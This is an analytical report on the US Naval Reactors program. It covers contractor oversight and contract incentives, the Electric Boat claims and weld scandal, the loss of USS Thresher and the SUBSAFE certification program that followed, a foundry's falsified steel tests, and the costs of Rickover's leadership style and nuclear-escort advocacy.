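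Naval Reactors also tries to prevent this kind of drift by setting requirements that it expects to meet and granting very few waivers. According to NASA, the shuttle program set requirements so demanding that it expected to miss some of them, and its manager then signed waivers. A new waiver stands out more at Naval Reactors than it would in a program that signs them routinely.

A waiver request sometimes leads headquarters to decide that a rule was too narrow and to broaden it. This is reasonable if the rule was wrong, but rewriting rules to fit what people are already doing could also normalize deviance. The main protection is that the new wording has to go through concurrence like any other change.

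Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the May 2003 session, three and a half months after the loss of Columbia. Bowman and the general manager told the audience that the accident had not led them to change the seminar. NASA did not regularly require such training for its own managers. NASA's team also wrote that raising a concern without full supporting data could be intimidating at the final review before a shuttle launch. By contrast, Bowman (2003) said in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that his program acted even on people's gut feelings.

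## How does the program oversee its contractors and shipyards?

Headquarters can decide what a valve seal should be made of, but private companies make and install it, run the laboratories, and build the ships. In 2003, program officials counted more than 900 suppliers. They said the government could not delegate its responsibility for safety to any of these companies. Naval Reactors therefore checks contractors' work, even though contractors are supposed to take as much care as they would if nobody were checking.

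### Why contractors accept it

The program's contractors accept night visits and halted jobs that most manufacturers would object to, largely because they have no other buyer for the work. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories work only on naval reactors. In 2003 NASA counted 30 to 35 critical suppliers and described many of the key contractors as "basically captive," because the nuclear Navy took a large share of what they made. The government also owns the laboratories, so it can replace the company that runs them without moving the work, as it did in 2018 when Fluor took over from Bechtel, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

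A powerful customer also has to understand what it is buying. If the government's engineers knew less than the contractor's, they would have to take the contractor's word that a crack was harmless. Headquarters therefore tries to employ people who know the details of the work as well as anyone at the laboratories.

But the Navy depends on its contractors too. If only one foundry can cast a certain part, the Navy cannot drop that foundry without delaying ships. The same is true of the two private yards that build all its nuclear ships. This dependence gave Electric Boat, one of the two, a strong bargaining position in its dispute with the Navy in the 1970s.

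### Inspectors on site

Inspectors need written requirements to check work against. Headquarters usually adapts these for warships from public standards, such as the NRC's rules for civilian reactors. The laboratories draft the details and headquarters approves them. After that, a contractor normally needs written permission to depart from a requirement.

In 2003 about 240 people worked in the program's field offices, with about 70 at each of the two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The shipyards together employ 70,000 people, so the field staff there can watch only a small part of the work.

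Most of the shipyard representatives were naval officers who had once been enlisted reactor operators. They could arrive unannounced on any of the three daily shifts, and sometimes spent two hours watching a single job. When they found a fault, they wrote a deficiency report, and the manager responsible had to reply with a plan to fix it. At the laboratories, managers had a week to reply.

A representative could also stop unsafe work on the spot. If a representative ordered a training reactor to shut down, the reactor could not restart until the admiral agreed. Program officials said their representatives seldom had to use this power, because managers knew how serious it would look and usually stopped the job first.

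Inspectors who see the same managers every day may start to sympathize with them. The program guards against this mainly by choosing the heads of its field offices from headquarters staff, who often return there to take top jobs. Their careers therefore depend more on the admiral than on the contractor's goodwill.

Every two years, about 20 senior people from headquarters audit each nuclear shipyard, and the director presents the findings in person. The engineers who wrote a requirement go along to see how people carry it out. A professional auditor with a checklist could tell whether a welder had followed a rule, but the engineer who wrote the rule can also see when it makes no sense in a cramped compartment, and change it. Electric Boat's director of radiological controls described a five-day visit in June 2018 in which the team inspected work sites, watched jobs in progress and interviewed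 employees (Spadafora 2018).

Before the auditors arrive, the yard has to write an assessment of its own weaknesses. The local field office writes another, and the auditors compare both with what they find. They criticize the yard for any problem its assessment missed, so managers have a reason to admit problems early.

The program audits its laboratories frequently. During its 1991 review, GAO looked at 919 formal audits of the laboratories by field offices over three years, or about six a week, and 28 more by headquarters. One laboratory wrote 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a month. GAO found that nearly all the problems were minor, and NASA took the numbers as a sign of thoroughness. That interpretation is reasonable, but auditors who find hundreds of small faults can still miss a large one.

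Oversight is weaker at the suppliers. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks contractors' work for the whole Pentagon, inspects their critical processes. Naval Reactors picks the inspectors individually, gives them technical direction and audits their work. Even so, program officials said in 2003 that headquarters did not necessarily learn of a supplier's problem immediately.

The program relies heavily on what it calls objective quality evidence, which means records, such as test results and material certificates, that prove work meets its requirements. These records are only useful if the people who make them are honest. For decades, one foundry falsified tests on steel for submarine hulls.

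### Two laboratories, now one company

Naval Reactors also has Bettis and Knolls review each other's reactor designs. NASA reported that the reviewing laboratory also led the design of some components and could suggest ideas for the rest. This brought in more ideas but made the reviewer somewhat less independent. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, Bettis led the design of the reactor plant for the newest carriers, the Ford class. Knolls led the design of the plants for the Virginia-class attack submarines and the larger Columbia class, which will carry ballistic missiles.

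In 2003 rival companies ran the two laboratories, with a Bechtel subsidiary at Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary at Knolls. Fluor now runs both, so the same company has an interest in a design and in the review of it. A Knolls engineer who found a mistake in a Bettis design would now embarrass his own employer rather than a competitor. The reviews are probably still useful, because the laboratories still have separate staffs with long experience of different ships.

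### What the contracts reward

The program pays its contractors in different ways, and each gives them a different reason to be careful or careless. This was the arrangement in 2003:

| Contractor | Form of payment | Who pays if the work costs more than expected? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors, including the laboratories | Costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus | The government | Little reason to save money |
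| Key component suppliers | Fixed price | The supplier | Temptation to skimp or hide a defect |
| Shipyards | Rewards and penalties for cost and schedule | The yard loses some of its profit | Pressure to hurry, and disputes over who caused the delay |

Suppose a laboratory expects a series of tests to cost $10 million and will earn a fee of $300,000. One result looks odd, and an engineer asks for another $1 million of tests. If headquarters agrees, the government pays the extra million and the fee stays at $300,000, so the laboratory would earn nothing extra by refusing the request. If the contract included a bonus for finishing by June, the manager would have a reason to ignore the odd result.

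The drawback is that the company also earns nothing extra for finding a cheaper way to do the tests. Naval Reactors has to control the cost itself by deciding what work is necessary. The company's strongest incentive is to keep the contract when it comes up for renewal.

A fixed price suits a part that the supplier has made before and that the Navy can describe exactly. Under that arrangement, a supplier that machines a pump casing badly has to pay for another one, so it has good reason to get it right. But it also saves money if nobody notices the fault, so outside inspection is more important at the suppliers, where the program has the least of it.

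The laboratories' present contract still uses a fixed fee. The Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* put the cost at $8.5 billion for the five years to September 2023, with an option for five more years at the same price. The government and Fluor, the contractor, set the fee each year by a formula, and Fluor receives only half of the resulting amount. The fee does not change if actual costs differ from the estimate. The contract names a single Fluor executive with sole corporate authority and accountability for the company's performance, which comes close to Rickover's demand that one person be held responsible.

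The government exercised the option, so the contract runs until 2028, according to Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. The Navy pays for some of the work separately. In October 2026 it awarded Fluor another $2.41 billion, again at cost plus a fixed fee (Obando, 2026, *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*).

### The dispute with Electric Boat

Shipbuilding contracts caused far more trouble. In the 1970s Electric Boat, a division of General Dynamics, was building Los Angeles-class attack submarines under two contracts, and its costs far exceeded the contract price. The company filed claims against the Navy. A shipbuilder files a claim to seek payment for extra work it believes the customer caused, for example by changing the design.

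Rickover thought the shipbuilders' claims were inflated and fought them. He believed one root cause was that private yards had hired too many workers too quickly. He also wanted a Navy-owned yard to resume building nuclear ships, which would have given the Navy an alternative to yards like Electric Boat.

The Navy settled in June 1978, using a law that lets officials change a contract for the sake of national defense. According to Time's *General Dynamics Under Fire*, the settlement was worth $484 million to the company. GAO put the company's expected loss at $359 million. The two sums total $843 million, nearly a third of the $2,668 million that the submarines were then expected to cost. The two sides agreed to split any further overrun equally, up to $100 million.

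A year and a half later, the overrun was only $3 million. By December 1980 it had reached $46 million, according to GAO's *Two Contracts for Nuclear Attack Submarines* (1981). Time reported that in 1981 Electric Boat's own inspectors discovered that workers had left out critical welds on several submarines and faked reports to hide it. The company had to reinspect all the welds and make repairs, which cost about $100 million.

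The company tried to get the money back from the Navy, arguing that its contracts' insurance against construction risks covered the cost of correcting its own workers' mistakes. Under the settlement, the company had to pay at least half of any overrun. If the insurance had paid to correct the welds instead, the company would have had much less financial reason to get them right.

P. Takis Veliotis, Electric Boat's general manager, gave the company's side to a congressional subcommittee in March 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), he admitted to several problems but blamed the delays on Navy designers and inspectors, Navy-supplied equipment, and a "large volume" of design changes ordered after construction began. His complaint about the changes may have been fair, since altering a half-built submarine can mean tearing out finished work.

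The evidence on quality favors the Navy. In April 1982, GAO's *Cost Growth and Delivery Delays in Submarine Construction at Electric Boat* found continuing weaknesses in how the yard conducted inspections and ensured that faults were corrected. The Navy had already pointed out weaknesses in the yard's quality program, which the yard had not fully fixed. GAO also expected costs to keep rising, because the yard's budgets still left out some of the labor it would need. By July 1983 the company had delivered 14 of the 19 submarines and written off $487 million in losses, according to GAO's *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claim Settlement at Electric Boat* (1984). That was $128 million more than it had expected in 1978.

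The affair's implications for Naval Reactors are less clear. The program both sets the requirements for a submarine's reactor plant and checks that the yard meets them. For the rest of the ship, according to NASA's 2003 study, other Navy offices divide these jobs, and a separate corps of shipbuilding supervisors and the yard itself watch for construction faults. If the division was similar in 1981, Rickover's representatives were not mainly responsible for welds in the hull. But they worked in the same yard while people there were faking records, so a high standard in the reactor compartment evidently did not spread to the whole yard.

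Naval Reactors also had no control over what more senior officials did. Edward Hidalgo, who became Secretary of the Navy in 1979, was consulting for General Dynamics within eleven months of leaving the Pentagon. Veliotis later alleged an unspoken understanding that the company would look after Hidalgo in return for his help with the settlement. Hidalgo called anyone who said so a liar, and Veliotis's word is weak evidence by itself. Rickover was open to suspicion too, because he had accepted gifts from the company.

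### Does close oversight slow the yards?

American submarines are now late both in construction and in repair. The attack submarine fleet lost 15,000 operational days to maintenance delays over ten years, according to *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026). That equals about four submarines sitting idle for the whole decade. The Navy spent an estimated $3.4 billion to support the idle ships and their crews.

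The Navy aims to build one Columbia-class and two Virginia-class submarines a year. In 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out the full cost and schedule of expanding the shipyards and their suppliers enough to meet that goal.

Critics of close oversight can point to the time it takes. A yard may have to wait for headquarters to approve a technical detail. At several suppliers of parts for nuclear ships, a government quality specialist found that inspectors had scheduled some checks that nobody required and others too often (Kaneshiro (2024), in *DCMA insight keeps Navy nuclear programs on time*). Each check takes up the time of people who could be making parts.

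*Delegate to Innovate* (Clare, 2026) also criticizes bureaucracy but treats Rickover as the model for avoiding it. Clare, a retired Navy captain, argues that major weapons take 12 years on average because the Pentagon spreads authority over too many offices. Rickover had enough authority to make decisions himself, and got a nuclear submarine to sea in about five years. On this view, one demanding overseer does less harm than many mild ones who all have to agree. That fits the program's early history, when Rickover's oversight was intense and ships were built quickly.

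GAO's findings mostly point to problems with labor and supplies. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that by August 2021 the workforce on the first Columbia submarine had completed less work than planned, partly because it had to fix mistakes and materials arrived late. Short of skilled workers, the builders responded by assigning more extra workers to the Columbia class than to the Virginia class, which contributed to delays on the Virginias. At about the same time, GAO recommended better inspection of the Columbia's suppliers to avoid further delays, according to Shephard Media's *Latest GAO report on Columbia class focuses on supplier base*. Defective parts cost much less to replace at the factory than after installation in a submarine.

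The Navy's oversight seems too weak in some places. In 2024 GAO wanted the Columbia's shipbuilder to explain more fully why its costs and progress differed from the plan, as its contract already required. The Navy's own four shipyards are in poor condition, which is another problem for maintenance, and rebuilding them could take over 50 years and cost more than $200 billion. GAO's *Rebuilding the Navy's Shipyards* found that nobody is required to evaluate the effort's costs, risks and performance regularly.

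Past output also suggests that Naval Reactors is not the main bottleneck. In 1981, with Rickover still in charge, Electric Boat alone delivered six attack submarines and one much larger missile submarine. Today the goal for the two private yards together is three submarines a year. The comparison makes the yard's 1981 performance look better than it was, because some of those ships were late and the yard was in the middle of the welding scandal. Still, the program's oversight could explain the difference only if it were far heavier now than under Rickover. A shortage of skilled workers and reliable suppliers is a more likely explanation, though cutting unnecessary inspections would probably help a little.

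## What did the loss of USS Thresher change?

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Searchers found no radioactivity above background levels, so the loss does not count against the Navy's reactor record. But the reactor had probably shut down minutes before the submarine sank, and Rickover's rules for a shutdown may have deprived the crew of their best chance of reaching the surface. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out or let it recover from flooding. SUBSAFE gives the final say on safety requirements to people who do not have to deliver the ship, which is nearly the opposite of how Naval Reactors works.

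### The last dive

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet attack submarines. Its test depth, the deepest it could operate, was reportedly 1,300 feet, up from 700 feet for the previous class. The Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, which had built the submarine, had just finished overhauling it. The overhaul was planned to take six months and 35,000 man-days, but it took nearly nine months and more than 100,000 man-days.

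The submarine left for sea trials on April 9 with 17 civilians aboard, from the yard and from equipment manufacturers. The next morning it began a deep dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, while the rescue ship Skylark listened on an underwater telephone. The Navy's network of seabed microphones, which was then secret, also picked up sounds from the submarine. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) gives these times:

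| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:47 | Thresher reports that it is starting the dive |
| About 9:09 | It reaches test depth |
| 9:09:48 to 9:11:18 | A sound that could be air blowing into the ballast tanks |
| 9:11 | The reactor's main coolant pumps stop running at high speed |
| 9:13 | Message to Skylark: "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow" |
| 9:13:30 to 9:14 | A second sound like a ballast blow |
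| 9:16 and 9:17 | Two garbled messages, one apparently containing the words "test depth" |
| 9:18 | A sound like a hull imploding |

### A burst pipe or an electrical failure?

The court of inquiry could not establish the cause for certain, but it thought the disaster had most likely begun with a leak in the engine room, through a hole the size of a pipe two to five inches wide. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, presents the Navy's account, in which a pipe joint failed and the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Salt water short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air lines.

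The court's figures show how little time the crew would have had. At 700 feet, a two-inch hole lets in 7.9 tons of water a minute. A four-inch hole has four times the area and lets in 31.7 tons. Blowing the tanks with compressed air removed 12.4 tons a minute at that depth, and the drain pump removed only 1.1. Flow through a hole rises with the square root of depth, so at 1,300 feet the four-inch hole would let in about 43 tons a minute. Compressed air also pushes out less water as the outside pressure rises.

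Nobody had tested the ballast system at depth. The court of inquiry ordered a full blow of the ballast tanks on Thresher's sister ship, USS Tinosa. Air cools as it expands, and within about 30 seconds ice had blocked the strainers in the air lines and the pressure had crushed them.

The court also had good reason to suspect the pipes. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, in which a melted silver alloy fills the gap between two pieces of pipe. A brazed joint can look sound and pass a pressure test even if the alloy has bonded to very little of the metal. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships told Portsmouth to keep at least one team testing joints with ultrasound throughout the overhaul. By late November the team had tested 145 joints and rejected 20 of them, or 13.8 percent. If the rest failed at the same rate, Sullivan noted, more than 400 joints were substandard.

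The yard then stopped testing old joints, because continuing would have meant stripping insulation off the pipes. It told Thresher's captain but not the Bureau of Ships. Many senior officers believed that a joint was sound if it had survived more than 40 dives to test depth and a series of explosive shock tests. NASA's managers later reasoned similarly about the O-rings on the space shuttle.

Bruce Rule, a naval acoustics expert who testified at the inquiry, argues that the accident began with an electrical problem. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* gives his account, in which the electrical supply became unstable at about 9:09 and failed at 9:11, the coolant pumps stopped, and the reactor scrammed. The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher* reports that Rule believes there was no flooding,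 because the recordings contain no sound of high-pressure water hitting the inside of the submarine.

The two accounts differ mainly over what the pumps did at 9:11. The court could not tell whether they had stopped or the crew had switched them to low speed. It simulated both possibilities on a computer and preferred the switch to low speed. In that version, a leak through a hole slightly over four inches wide began at about 9:09, and propulsion lasted until at least 9:12:30.

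The missing sound of water is a serious objection to the flooding account. In a drydock demonstration for the court, a jet of water at test-depth pressure was tremendously loud. But the first sound like a ballast blow began more than a minute before the pumps changed speed, and a crew whose only problem was an unsteady electrical supply would have had little reason to blow the tanks. That sound may have been something else, so neither argument is conclusive. The Navy still stands by the court's findings. Both accounts include a reactor shutdown and a ballast system that failed to bring the submarine up.

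### The reactor's part

Much of what the public knows about the reactor's part in the loss comes from a lawsuit. James Bryant, a retired captain who commanded a Thresher-class submarine, sued for the inquiry's records in 2019. In February 2020 a judge ordered the Navy to start reviewing 300 pages a month (Eatinger, *Fifty-Seven Years Later*, 2020). The first release came that September, and some of Naval Reactors' internal papers followed in 2022 and 2023, according to NR-HA. In The Independent's *Skipper* (2021), Bryant said he had found no cover-up, but he thought the Navy's procedures had not kept pace with its technology.

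The released testimony shows that Rickover was involved in a decision that made a reactor shutdown more likely. In April 1961, hours before Thresher's first sea trials, he attended a meeting where participants decided to run the reactor's coolant pumps at high speed during deep dives, so that the submarine could accelerate quickly toward the surface in an emergency. The crew followed the same policy on Thresher's last dive.

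Bryant's team explained in a 2021 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that at high speed the pumps needed so much electricity that only the ship's steam-driven generators could supply it. If the generators stopped, the pumps stopped too, and the reactor scrammed. At low speed the pumps could have run off the battery, so the reactor could have kept working. The team thought running the pumps faster gave little advantage.

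Rickover's procedure after a scram was to shut off the steam to the engine room, presumably to stop the turbines from chilling a reactor that was no longer making much heat. But this also took away the main engines, leaving an electric motor that could push the submarine at about 5 knots.

The reactor still held useful heat. Rickover testified that after a scram, or emergency shutdown, enough heat remained to make steam for a few minutes and drive a submarine to the surface. This is plausible because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a tenth of full power gives nearly half of full speed.

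Naval Reactors already had a procedure for using this steam. According to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Rickover had authorized it only on USS George Washington, the US Navy's first ballistic-missile submarine, and the released records contain no explanation for this restriction. The Day's *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?* (2020) asks whether Rickover was too focused on avoiding a reactor accident.

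Naval Reactors approved the procedure for general use after the loss. The court also recommended running the pumps at low speed on deep dives. Nobody can know whether either change would have saved Thresher. The court thought that if the main turbines had kept running much longer, the submarine could have surfaced despite a leak from almost any of its pipes. If Rule is right and there was no flood, a few minutes of steam might have helped even more.

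The steam rule shows that the safest choice for a reactor can endanger the ship. An office that counts only reactor accidents will notice dangers to the reactor more easily than dangers to the ship.

Rickover's careful selection of officers may also have contributed to the loss. Thresher's captain and second in command had been in their jobs for three months and had never served on a deep-diving submarine of this kind. No senior officer reviewed their plan for the dive. In a flooding drill at the pier, the crew had needed 20 minutes to isolate a leak, and the Navy turned down the chief engineer's request for more engineering drills. The Chief of Naval Personnel testified that experienced officers were scarce because Rickover had rejected well-qualified captains of diesel submarines. He added that he respected Rickover's reasons for being selective.

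### How SUBSAFE works

Investigators found that the Navy had built its nuclear submarines to two standards, with very exacting requirements for the reactor plants and looser ones for the rest of the ship, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. The Portsmouth shipyard sometimes treated specifications as goals rather than requirements. Nobody in the Navy worked solely on submarine safety. Over four years, the annual shipbuilding program had grown from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the limit on the Bureau of Ships' civilian staff in Washington had fallen from 3,800 to 3,100.

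The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification rules that December. The program has a narrow purpose: to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover if it floods. It does not cover fires, weapons or the reactor, which have their own safety programs. For a pipe that carries seawater, Sullivan's description implies these steps:

1. **Boundary.** Engineers mark on the submarine's drawings every structure and component that it needs to stay watertight or to recover. The pipe is inside this boundary. A pipe that carries drinking water from a tank to the galley probably is not.
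2. **Design.** The construction contract makes the SUBSAFE requirements binding, and the designers have to meet them.
3. **Material.** The yard controls the metal from the purchase contract through inspection, storage and installation, so that the right alloy ends up in the right place.
4. **Evidence.** The people who weld and test the pipe record what they did and sign for it. These records are the program's objective quality evidence. Without them the Navy will not certify the pipe, however good the weld is.
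5. **Checking.** The yard and the Navy office that supervises it each state formally that the work complies. Auditors then inspect a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
6. **Certification.** A senior official reviews the whole package, including any dissenting opinions, before allowing sea trials. A second review after the trials clears the submarine for unrestricted operations.
7. **Re-entry control.** If a mechanic later opens the pipe to replace a valve, the certificate no longer covers that part of the ship until the crew or yard has restored it. The people who authorize, perform and test the repair all have to sign for it.
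8. **Inspection in service.** Crews and yards keep checking critical parts for wear and corrosion for as long as the submarine operates.

The fourth step is the biggest change from 1961, when the Portsmouth yard's commander certified that Thresher's machinery was strong and well built. His certificate gave an opinion about the whole ship, whereas under SUBSAFE an inspector should be able to find the test result for a particular joint.

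The program also tries to make people care about the paperwork. At mandatory annual training, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### Who can say no

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which succeeded the Bureau of Ships. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and performance. Engineers with technical authority set the requirements, and only they can waive them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance.

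Suppose an inspector finds a weld slightly thinner than the rules allow, two weeks before sea trials. The program manager would like to sail on time but cannot decide that the weld is good enough. A technical authority can, but must identify the risk and take responsibility for accepting it. The safety office then checks that the yard has either repaired the weld or obtained the waiver. Naval Reactors would handle the same question quite differently:

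| | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement? | The technical authority | The responsible section, with the concurrence of others |
| Who worries about cost and schedule? | The program manager | The same engineers and the director |
| Who checks the work? | The yard, its Navy supervisors and a separate safety office | The contractor, field representatives and headquarters engineers |
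| Who settles a dispute over a requirement? | The technical authority | The director |

The separation is incomplete. The executive in charge of submarine programs certifies new submarines and also has an interest in delivering them. But the certification package reaches that executive only after the technical authority and the safety office have approved it.

The two arrangements probably suit different organizations. Naval Reactors has one director, a small expert headquarters and responsibility for its plants from design to disposal. Responsibility for the rest of a submarine passes among designers, yards, repair bases and crews, and no one person could know all of it in the same detail. Separate authorities partly make up for this, because a program manager who wants to take a shortcut needs someone else's agreement. The drawback is that engineers may come to see safety as the safety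 office's job, an attitude Naval Reactors tries to prevent.

### Has it worked?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a submarine that had one.

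Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years, with about a 1 in 40,000 chance of one or none. But the old rate comes mostly from diesel submarines, many of them primitive. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost, eight years after Nautilus first put to sea, and one loss is too few to estimate a reliable rate for nuclear submarines.

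The Navy also changed how it designed and operated submarines. It immediately limited every submarine to 500 feet until it understood the disaster better. The court recommended stronger ballast systems, replacing larger brazed joints with welded ones, valves that crews could close from a distance, and better simulators for practicing floods. According to Sullivan, the Navy worked the court's recommendations into its design and operating requirements as well as SUBSAFE. Better ballast systems and the new steam procedure could have prevented losses even without certification. Certification helps ensure that each ship gets such improvements and keeps them through later repairs, but the loss figures don't show how much it contributed compared with the other changes.

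Scorpion is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it seems. Sullivan said the submarine probably sank for reasons the program would not have addressed. But the Navy still does not know the exact cause, according to a summary of a Popular Mechanics article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). One theory is that seawater leaked in and short-circuited the battery, the kind of accident SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If that theory is right, the loss would support the program's methods, but it would also mean the Navy was still sending vulnerable submarines to sea five years after Thresher.

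The program later developed some of the problems it was supposed to cure. After a series of incidents in the mid-1980s, senior reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success." People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements, as the Portsmouth yard had before Thresher sank. It counts in the program's favor that the Navy noticed this time before losing a submarine.

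The Navy did not set up the independent safety office until September 1985. SUBSAFE kept its clean record for its first 22 years without that office, so the record is weak evidence on whether a separate office is necessary. NASA (2002) nevertheless listed independent compliance checks among the program's key strengths.

### The steel that failed its tests

SUBSAFE's reliance on written evidence also makes it vulnerable to falsified records. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength cast steel for submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, who became its director of metallurgy, falsified toughness tests for about half the steel it made for the Navy, according to KXL's *Metallurgist In Washington State Sentenced To Prison For Faking Tests On Navy* (2022). The castings went into 30 submarines. A judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in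 prison, and the foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.8 million to settle with the government.

Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed at sea. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk and had to pay for extra maintenance to keep the submarines seaworthy. Presumably the hulls had enough safety margin to tolerate weaker steel, or were never in the kind of collision the toughness requirement was meant for. Some of the submarines counted in SUBSAFE's clean record probably did not meet its requirements.

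For more than three decades the Navy had signed certificates for steel that had failed its tests. An audit that checks whether every casting has a certificate will not catch this, because Thomas's castings had them. Better record-keeping would not have helped much, because the records were complete.

Investigators exposed the fraud by comparing the foundry's internal records with the results Thomas had certified, The Daily Herald reported. An auditor who asked for the original laboratory data could perhaps have done the same years earlier. The fraud would have been harder to hide from independent testing. If half the castings had false results, a random sample of four would have included at least one 94 percent of the time, and a second laboratory would probably have found that casting too brittle.

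## What did Rickover's way of leading cost?

After Thresher sank, the Chief of Naval Personnel complained that Rickover had turned away too many good captains. Other officers accepted that his reactors worked, but thought the Navy had given up too many people, too much money and too much control over its own decisions to get them.

### How he treated people

Edward Beach's foreword to Duncan's authorized history contains one of the harshest descriptions of Rickover. Beach was a submarine officer who had helped Rickover since 1947 and later commanded the nuclear submarine Triton. He compares Rickover to a tyrant and says that contractors and naval officers feared him and that many hated him. Young officers were "literally quaking" before their interviews, which Beach calls unfair and personally destructive. Rickover seldom asked about nuclear engineering, and Beach thinks the real purpose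 of the interviews was to establish Rickover's dominance from the start.

If Beach is right, the interviews did little to improve safety. Rickover's staff had already questioned the candidates and sent him only good ones. Beach says the candidates Rickover rejected were as able as those he accepted. Rickover thought the interviews weeded out people who would not cope at sea. An unfair interview shows how someone behaves under pressure, but that may not predict how he would handle a steam leak.

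Life at headquarters was hard too. Rickover expected people to cancel family plans he had approved long before, and usually punished mistakes with unpaid overtime. He called back Paul Dignan, who had served under him in China, just as Dignan was about to get command of a ship. Duncan says Rickover could be loud and abusive in an argument and lost some excellent people because of personal clashes.

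The best counterargument is that many others stayed. When Rickover left, his hundred most senior people had been in the program for 15 years on average, and none of the 21 section heads had joined after 1970. Duncan thinks they stayed because Rickover gave engineers real responsibility, listened to technical arguments and shielded them from bureaucracy. They also believed the work was important to the country. But we can't learn much from the people who stayed about how he affected those who left, and Duncan doesn't say how many left.

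Some of the strain continued after Rickover left the program. After the Charleston cheating scandal in 2014, the program's director promised to put less pressure on the instructors there. Rickover had left 32 years earlier, so his temper cannot have been the only cause of the strain.

Rickover also influenced officer education well beyond his own program. Largely because of him, the Naval Academy replaced general degrees and mandatory language courses with technical majors. This gave the Navy more officers who understood their machines, but probably fewer who knew much about strategy and foreign countries.

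### Nuclear escorts

Rickover wanted reactors in large surface warships as well as submarines. An oil-burning escort may have to slow down to refuel when the nuclear carrier it protects does not. In 1961 he proposed to Congress that combat ships over 8,000 tons have nuclear power.

Nuclear ships cost more to build, so the Navy could afford fewer of them. In 1967 Rickover argued against comparing a few nuclear escorts with a larger number of conventional ones at the same total cost, because the two types could do different things. Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, replied that under repeated attack the Navy might need to replace damaged escorts more urgently than it needed to save fuel.

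Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, Chief of Naval Operations from 1970 to 1974, was the best-known critic of Rickover's plans. He thought the Navy urgently needed more ships to match the Soviet fleet, and that it could not get enough if it bought too many nuclear ones. He came to favor what he called a "High-Low Navy," a mix of expensive ships and cheaper ones.

The Navy's own analysis gave Rickover some support. A supplement to a study of escorts that Zumwalt directed in 1967 found so little difference in cost between nuclear and conventional escorts of equal capability that the Navy could justify 14 to 18 nuclear ones. Zumwalt thought the supplement had little value and said he had produced it mainly to stop Rickover from obstructing the rest of the study. Zumwalt did not always advocate cheap ships. According to an essay from the Naval History and Heritage Command, his first plan as head of the Navy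 emphasized sophisticated ships and did not mention the "High-Low" idea.

For a few years Congress settled the argument in Rickover's favor. In March 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, he told Congressman Bob Wilson that a statement of national policy would help the program most. By August Congress had passed one, known as Title VIII, which required nuclear power for new submarines, aircraft carriers and the warships that accompanied carriers, unless the president advised that this was not in the national interest. President Nixon signed it with reservations, a few days before he resigned.

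The law did not lead to a nuclear surface fleet. The Navy bought its last nuclear cruiser in fiscal 1975, and in the late 1970s it had to choose a ship to carry Aegis, its new air-defense system. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Nuclear-Powered Surface Ships* (2011) gives these estimates for the three options:

| Ship | Displacement | Cost to buy, compared with the conventional ship |
|---|---|---|
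| New nuclear strike cruiser | 17,200 tons | About twice as much |
| Modified version of an existing nuclear cruiser | 12,100 tons | 30 to 50 percent more |
| Conventional cruiser based on a destroyer hull | 9,500 tons | Same |

The Navy chose conventional cruisers, ten of which could be bought for the price of five nuclear strike cruisers or about seven modified nuclear cruisers. In October 1978 President Carter, who had served under Rickover, signed a law that replaced the preference for nuclear power with a call for "cost-effective" ships.

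The Navy retired all nine of its nuclear cruisers in the 1990s. The last four built served only 16 to 19 years, although the end of the Cold War presumably shortened their careers.

Rickover's case for nuclear surface ships had some merit. In 2006 the Navy estimated that nuclear power would add $600 million to $800 million to the price of a surface warship. For a medium-sized ship, fuel savings would cover that increase at an average oil price of somewhere between $70 and $225 a barrel over the ship's life. A nuclear ship could also reach a distant crisis faster and stay there longer. In 2008 Congress again made nuclear power the default for major warships, but the Navy soon proposed canceling the cruiser that Congress had in mind. Rickover never wanted reactors in every ship, and told Congress in 1974 that most surface ships would have to burn oil.

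The Navy eventually agreed with Rickover about carriers, which are now all nuclear, and with Zumwalt about escorts. Whatever the military case for nuclear cruisers, Rickover could have run submarine reactors just as carefully without them.

### The Los Angeles class

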